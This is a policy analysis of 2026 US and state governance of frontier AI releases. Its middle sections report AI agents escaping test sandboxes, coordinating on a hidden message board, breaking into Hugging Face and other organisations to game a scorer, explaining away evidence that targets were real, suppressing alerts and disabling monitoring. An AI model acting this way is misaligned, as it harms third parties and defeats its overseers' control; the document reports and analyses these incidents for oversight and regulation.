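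On 17 July CNBC reported that officials had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models. The report, republished in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter. One said future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, and a source said Gold Eagle would put officials in charge of which companies could have new models. CNBC concluded that the future of Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing was in doubt. A White House official again denied approving releases and called all meetings and tests voluntary.

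The denial does not fully rebut the report, because officials could leave the launch date to a company and still decide who gets the model first. Trump's order lets developers and the government choose early partners together but does not give officials a veto. CNBC's sources described a stronger power, though they may have been describing a plan that the administration later softened or dropped.

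Events since then suggest that the companies kept much of their control. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, and its researchers used the model to find two flaws that an attacker could combine to break out of Chrome's protections (Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026)). Daybreak customers were the first to get GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies for its access programme. Officials may have privately reviewed the companies' lists of approved users, since the administration has not disclosed its trusted partners.

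Choosing early customers can also affect competition. A security company that gets a new model two weeks early can find more flaws and sell better protection than its competitors. In May, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Without public criteria, outsiders cannot check whether officials kept to that position when they reviewed OpenAI's list.

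### The dispute among Trump's allies

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser and still co-led his council of science and technology advisers, publicly objected to the restrictions. He had defended the order against Anthropic earlier in June, but after the request to OpenAI he wrote that Trump had been right to adopt a pro-innovation strategy and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong new model.

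Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive of alarming Washington about Mythos, but conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning about its hacking ability (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). He disagreed with Lutnick and the security officials largely about whether slowing American companies would do more harm than the models themselves.

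Other critics objected more to the method than to the delay. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Democrats made a similar complaint. Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, said the administration was deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

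The security case for a short delay is fairly strong, since withdrawing a model later cannot undo what attackers have learned from it. A limited preview lets officials and outside experts test the safeguards and defenders start repairs before the full release. AISI's jailbreaks show that GPT-5.6 needed such testing, and the public waited less than two weeks.

OpenAI replied that a government access process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI therefore argued that broad access would help defenders more than attackers for now, though this advantage might shrink as models improved. But many targets are not well protected, which weakens the argument. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company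 networks once it had gained entry.

A limited release can also favour defenders if it includes enough of them. About 20 customers was a small group for this purpose. Project Glasswing had started with more than 50 organisations, and more than 30 open-source projects had joined one of OpenAI's repair initiatives by June, according to ITPro. A longer list, chosen by published criteria, would have addressed much of OpenAI's objection while keeping the model from anonymous users.

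## AI agents that left their test environments and the official response

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while it was testing its models' hacking ability, they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without being told to attack it. Nine days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Although these break-ins had real victims, the White House's public response consisted mostly of briefings and talks with industry. In June, by contrast, a jailbreak that by Anthropic's account exposed only minor flaws had led the Commerce Department to impose export controls on Fable 5 within about a day.

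### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that protect its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but all the agents could install software through the same internal package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this service to leave one another messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

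An internal OpenAI research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups, but never meant to release it. Agents running on Sol played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online on 10 July and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

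OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to others. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group, while a few refused.

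OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. However, some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face partly to search other test runs stored there for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

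METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR could not run the main model, and it analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such causes after serious incidents, and that these investigations could take weeks or months.

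### Missed warnings

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board.

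These events overlapped with the government's review of GPT-5.6. The limited preview began on 26 June, the same day agents first gained administrator access to the package service. On 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had cleared the general release, agents were reaching the internet again. Officials and outside testers were studying what customers might do with GPT-5.6, while the more immediate danger came mostly from a model that OpenAI would never sell. The leaders responsible for OpenAI's incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance, so even a company willing to tell officials everything might not have warned them.

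Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July, after agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's internal research systems.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the test environments,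 had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
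| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it revised this explanation. In its later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed the model's actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier context were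 much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most reruns. A model's tendency to explain away evidence matters for regulation because it is harder for an inspector to find than an open internet connection. Anthropic's own checks before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

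Government testers at Britain's AISI had similar trouble when they deliberately gave agents internet access. Agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

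### Why a release review can miss containment failures

The August framework reportedly favors reviewing models just before launch, which is too late to prevent a failure during testing. The main model in the Hugging Face attack would never have reached such a review. Anthropic didn't discover the January incident until August, months after Opus 4.6 went on sale.

Reviewing only a finished product can also give a misleadingly good result. OpenAI found that the instructions and software in the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Evaluators who tested only that version might see almost none of the behaviour that occurred inside the company.

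More testing can increase the danger. Testers may run hacking tasks thousands of times without safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that such tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. If the government requires more tests before release but not secure test environments, it could cause some of the incidents it wants to prevent.

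### Rules that could reach the testing stage

A legal duty to secure test environments would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because someone would have had to check that the internet connection was closed. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but did not know about the flaws the agents used. Monitoring would have helped more there. In hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. After the incident, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

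Incident reporting can help other companies find similar failures. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had published its own. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks. But a company cannot report an incident it has not discovered, and it has less reason to disclose one that harms nobody else. CNAS (2026) cites a warning from Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, that failures inside a company's own systems can stay hidden. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. US state laws also require some reports, but Axios found that these laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

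The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give federal authorities the power to shut down a model, but that power would have done little in this case. OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym run in June, but its staff did not think they needed to. By the time the company told the public, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for eight days. The power would be more useful against a developer that knew about a danger and refused to act, if officials also knew about the danger.

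Limits on internal use would apply directly to models like the one behind the attack. A rule could require a developer to test a new model's behaviour and set up monitoring before running thousands of copies of it with software tools. The rule would cover models that never go on sale, but it would slow research, and officials would need much more access to developers' internal work to enforce it. CNAS recommended better management of internal risks, more information sharing and a larger role for CAISI. All three would help the government notice a problem before launch, but none alone would give officials the power to stop a test.

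### What federal officials did

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on it and was monitoring it (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to question how rigorously it secured and monitored its tests. As the minority party, they could not force the company to answer.

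On 4 August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for a flexible system in which companies and the government share information and respond quickly to breaches. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, pointed to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Gold Eagle could help companies fix the flaws that agents exploit, but it does not control how developers run their tests.

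The White House finished its review framework by 1 August, so it had at least some time to respond to the Hugging Face attack. But Axios reported in September that the version it showed companies in early August had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before their release. Companies could not photograph or scan the document and had to rely largely on memory. A White House official said the administration was still working with industry on how to implement the framework.

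GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August, a month after agents running on Sol took part in the attack. Officials could reasonably distinguish the product, which has safeguards, from a test version with reduced ones. Still, the timing suggests the incident did not greatly reduce the government's interest in using OpenAI's models.

### Did the incidents delay any release?

None of the models known to have taken part in these incidents was withdrawn from customers as a result. OpenAI said the attack had not affected the availability of its products, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale. Anthropic paused some tests and training, but its partners still had access to Mythos 5 at the end of August.

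The incidents may have helped delay GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that when OpenAI slowed the model's release in August, the company said Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. But on 26 August OpenAI listed a two-week pause in training models intended for release among its responses to the incident. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

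According to OpenAI's technical report, agents using another internal model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. The attack gave the company another reason to strengthen its security before continuing with Astra, so it probably contributed to the delay. However, OpenAI's own policy already required stronger safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability.

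### Neglect or a lack of legal power?

US officials appear to take misuse more seriously than containment. In June they forced Fable 5 offline because of what a user might do with it, but they announced no comparable restriction after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Both risks come from the same hacking ability, so concern about that ability does not explain the different responses.

The government also had fewer suitable legal powers in July. Export controls can restrict who receives a model, but the main model in the attack had no customers, and barring foreigners from it would not have made the sandbox safer. Officials also had less to stop. OpenAI reported shutting down the workloads using that family of models by 23 July, two days after its disclosure. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had wanted to keep Fable 5 on the market. Favouritism towards OpenAI is a weaker explanation,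 because Anthropic also kept its models available after disclosing its own incidents.

The government's lack of legal power may explain why it issued no order in July, but it is a weaker explanation for why the August framework left out incident reporting. The White House did not need a new law to ask developers to report testing failures under a voluntary agreement, and an informal request had already persuaded OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Cairncross's comments suggest that the administration preferred to avoid detailed rules, even after the attack had shown that a review before launch leaves a gap. Officials may have made private requests, but developers announced the main changes themselves.

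### How developers changed their tests

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or testing. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all internal and external use with tools. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop when a task is impossible. The company paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety.

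Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and asked outside evaluators to block internet access by default, confirm that each task is solvable, and state clearly which systems an agent may attack. Prompts should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim that there is no access, which was false in all four incidents.

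Anthropic found that its new real-time blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but that its system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic also added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has deployed both newer models, though it calls their behaviour concerning. It is unsure how well the simulation predicts what they would do on the real internet.

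## State safety laws and California's suit against OpenAI

Federal officials issued no public order after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but California sued the company over the attack on 16 November 2026. Unlike the White House's voluntary review, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois carry penalties. They mainly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. This can affect a release, although none of the laws lets officials approve or forbid a model.

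### Who and what the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of SB 315's main duties begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The three laws share most of their wording.

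All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The count includes later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the state laws do not classify models by what they can do, so they exclude dangerous models trained with less computing power.

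The laws centre on "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

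The definition covers risks from a model's development, storage or use as well as its release, so it applies to unreleased models. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks.

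| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of internal risks | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
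| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Company statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Deployment means giving any third party access to the model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited release like Project Glasswing would therefore normally require a report.

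SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to drop a safeguard, the contract would override the state's rule.

### Can a state stop a release?

New York came closest to a ban on dangerous releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire article containing the ban and replaced it with one that has no such ban.

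The amendment also reduced the penalties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the changes bring the act closer to California's law, which could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 53 does not require this, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

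From January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of running the law. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and neither act says that officials can reject a statement because they consider a model dangerous.

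The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in each state, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, but that does not give it the power to approve models.

### When a company's own rules become binding

The laws are more likely to affect a release through the developer's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a company breaks it. For example, if a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test the safeguards of any model with critical hacking ability before its release, the company would break the law by skipping that test to launch sooner, even though no state requires the test itself.

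This makes it harder to tell whether the government or a company's own caution delayed a model. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra mainly because of its own safety policy. Ignoring any part of the policy that was in its SB 53 framework could have been illegal. But OpenAI would probably have followed the policy anyway, since it wrote the policy itself.

In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and its own safety commitments by releasing an earlier programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". A court deciding such a case would have to interpret the wording of the company's own safety framework, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

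Developers can also change their rules without the state's consent, but they have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a condition shortly before a launch that would have broken it. Having to explain the change publicly may matter more than a $1 million fine, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. It questions whether a law based on disclosure can adequately deal with catastrophic risk. SB 53 does make it harder for a company to break its promises quietly, because it forbids retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. However,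 a company with a weak safety framework can follow it and still release a dangerous model.

Illinois's audits will check compliance more systematically. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and provide the unredacted records the auditor needs. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

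The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. It compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. An Illinois auditor could report that a developer ignored its own release criteria but could not block the model's release.

### A containment failure under the three laws

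Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a large developer discovers that an agent has escaped from an internal test. The agent has broken into a hospital's network and disabled some equipment. One patient has been injured and others are in immediate danger.

This is a critical safety incident in all three states because the developer lost control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury". It does not matter that the model was never on sale. The developer would face these deadlines:

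| Deadline | What the developer must do | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on Tuesday 7 March | Alert the police or another suitable authority to the danger to life | All three |
| 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March | Report to New York's Department of Financial Services, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Tuesday 21 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |
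| Next regular summary | Include any new assessment of the risks of internal use | All three |
| Next annual audit | Give the auditor the records needed to check compliance | SB 315 |

If the developer missed the reports to all three states, it could owe up to $3 million in penalties for first violations. None of the laws would require it to stop the test, withdraw related models or delay its next release. But if its framework promised a pause after such an incident, the developer would have to pause or risk further penalties.

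If the agent steals the hospital's data but nobody is hurt, the developer might have nothing to report, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that category appears to require much greater damage. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers narrowed some of SB 53's incident categories to cover only incidents that actually cause harm.

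The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the agent had hidden its escape by sending false information to a monitor, the developer might have to report it even though nobody was hurt.

Under these limits, OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The attack caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, but a court might not treat a scorer as one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The laws require developers to plan for containment failures, but do not require them to report many failures that could serve as warnings.

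### California's case against OpenAI

In suing OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on two laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers harm to rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page does not mention SB 53, but the state could still use a breach of the act to show that a practice was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

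The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while the Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct. Under the older laws, the state does not have to prove that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but removed their safeguards for experiments and ran them in an exploitable test environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

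The state also says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies. The complaint lists other attacks by OpenAI's agents that were discovered later, including on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases holding health information. The state blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

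OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint does not specify how serious most of the 80-plus incidents were, and some may have been minor. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The attorney general had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September.

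Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This behaviour is closer to SB 53's category for deceptive models than the Hugging Face attack was. But using a company's disclosures against it could make other developers reluctant to publish more than the law requires.

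California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the practices, and it wants each of the two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

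A court order could therefore matter more than the penalties. If a judge required secure test environments and constant monitoring, OpenAI might have to delay a model until it had built them. The state would then influence releases through the testing stage, which the federal review largely does not cover. However, the remedies do not include withdrawing ChatGPT or requiring the state's approval for new models.

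OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new system for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, which contradicts the state's account of the investigation.

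Anthropic's four incidents support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and OpenAI itself says it missed warnings in May and June. California's nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The best-documented outside victim was a single company, so the state must persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing endangers the public generally.

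### The nonprofits' request for a halt

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits also rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

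California's case concerns how one company ran its tests, so a judge could order specific fixes. The nonprofits' case depends more on what future models might do, and no fix would fully meet their demand that the defendants stop developing them. A win for the nonprofits would affect releases far more, because the defendants could not release models they were forbidden to develop.

As private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which the attorney general does not have to do. They would also be asking a judge to impose a ban when California's legislature had just chosen transparency rules in SB 53. That law does not prevent a ban, because its duties add to those in other laws, but a court may hesitate to stop an entire industry's research under a general consumer law.

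### Washington's attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to limit such laws by executive order. IAPP reports that the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The threat of losing broadband funding could pressure a state without a court ruling.

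The order did not stop the states from acting. New York signed the RAISE Act later that month. Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Members of both parties sponsored the bill. California sued OpenAI in November.

Congress could override the laws more securely by passing a statute, and under SB 53's own terms federal law would then prevail, but Congress had not done so by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws. The federal review of new models gives the administration little help in court, because it is voluntary and a developer can take part while also obeying the state laws.

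The states have also prepared for a national reporting system. California and New York may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

### State laws or a single national rule

Supporters of a single rule argue that developers build one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy each state separately. Levi and colleagues describe the laws as an emerging patchwork. In the hospital example, the developer would have to report the same event to three states under two different deadlines. Federal agencies can also run classified tests and examine intelligence about attackers, which state officials usually cannot do.

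Differences among the state laws do not yet burden frontier developers much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. A company could write one framework for all three states and apply the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Compliance costs would rise if other states added conflicting technical requirements.

Lawsuits could create larger differences between states than the safety laws do. Every state has an attorney general, and each could ask a court to change how a developer tests its models. A California order on test environments might affect customers everywhere, although people in other states would have no vote on it. A national standard could prevent conflicting orders, but only if it also limited suits under general consumer and nuisance laws. Such a limit would remove the powers California is using against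 OpenAI.

Defenders of state action reply that Congress has not supplied an alternative. Brookings describes the federal debate as stalled and says California's approach can gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom stressed "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The California Attorney General's Office has urged Congress to reject limits on states' power to protect their residents.

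The case against OpenAI supports this argument. California's investigation revealed the figure of more than 80 losses of control, while the White House's August framework reportedly left out public incident reporting. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating equivalent duties, it would remove developers' main legal obligation in the United States to publish and follow safety rules.

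## Bills in Congress to block or delay dangerous models

On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration what rules it followed when it restricted an AI model. In their letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), they accepted that officials might have had real security concerns in June but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". By early December, members of Congress had proposed several laws that would let the government block a dangerous model under defined procedures, but none had passed.

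### The senators' questions

The senators asked nine questions in the letter. They wanted to know what standards a model had to fail before officials restricted it, and how officials distinguished an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They asked which laws the administration relied on, which officials made the decisions, and whether outside experts could take part in the tests. They also asked whether a company would get notice, a chance to respond with technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

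In one question, the senators asked what law allowed officials to informally request changes to a model while a company faced possible export controls or another penalty, and how officials recorded such requests. OpenAI's undisclosed changes to GPT-5.6 may have been requested this way.

The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. If the administration sent one, it did not publicly settle the main points, and in mid-October Conner was still asking which models the unpublished review framework covered. The senators argued in their letter that a predictable process would need a statute because Executive Order 14409 set up only a voluntary review. One of the five senators, Adam Schiff, introduced a bill in December.

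### Four bills

The idea of requiring approval before release predates the events of June. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a September 2025 Senate bill that would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in tests run by the Department of Energy.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. That version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require approval before release. It defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The risk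 must also be present or impending.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too immediate. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison.

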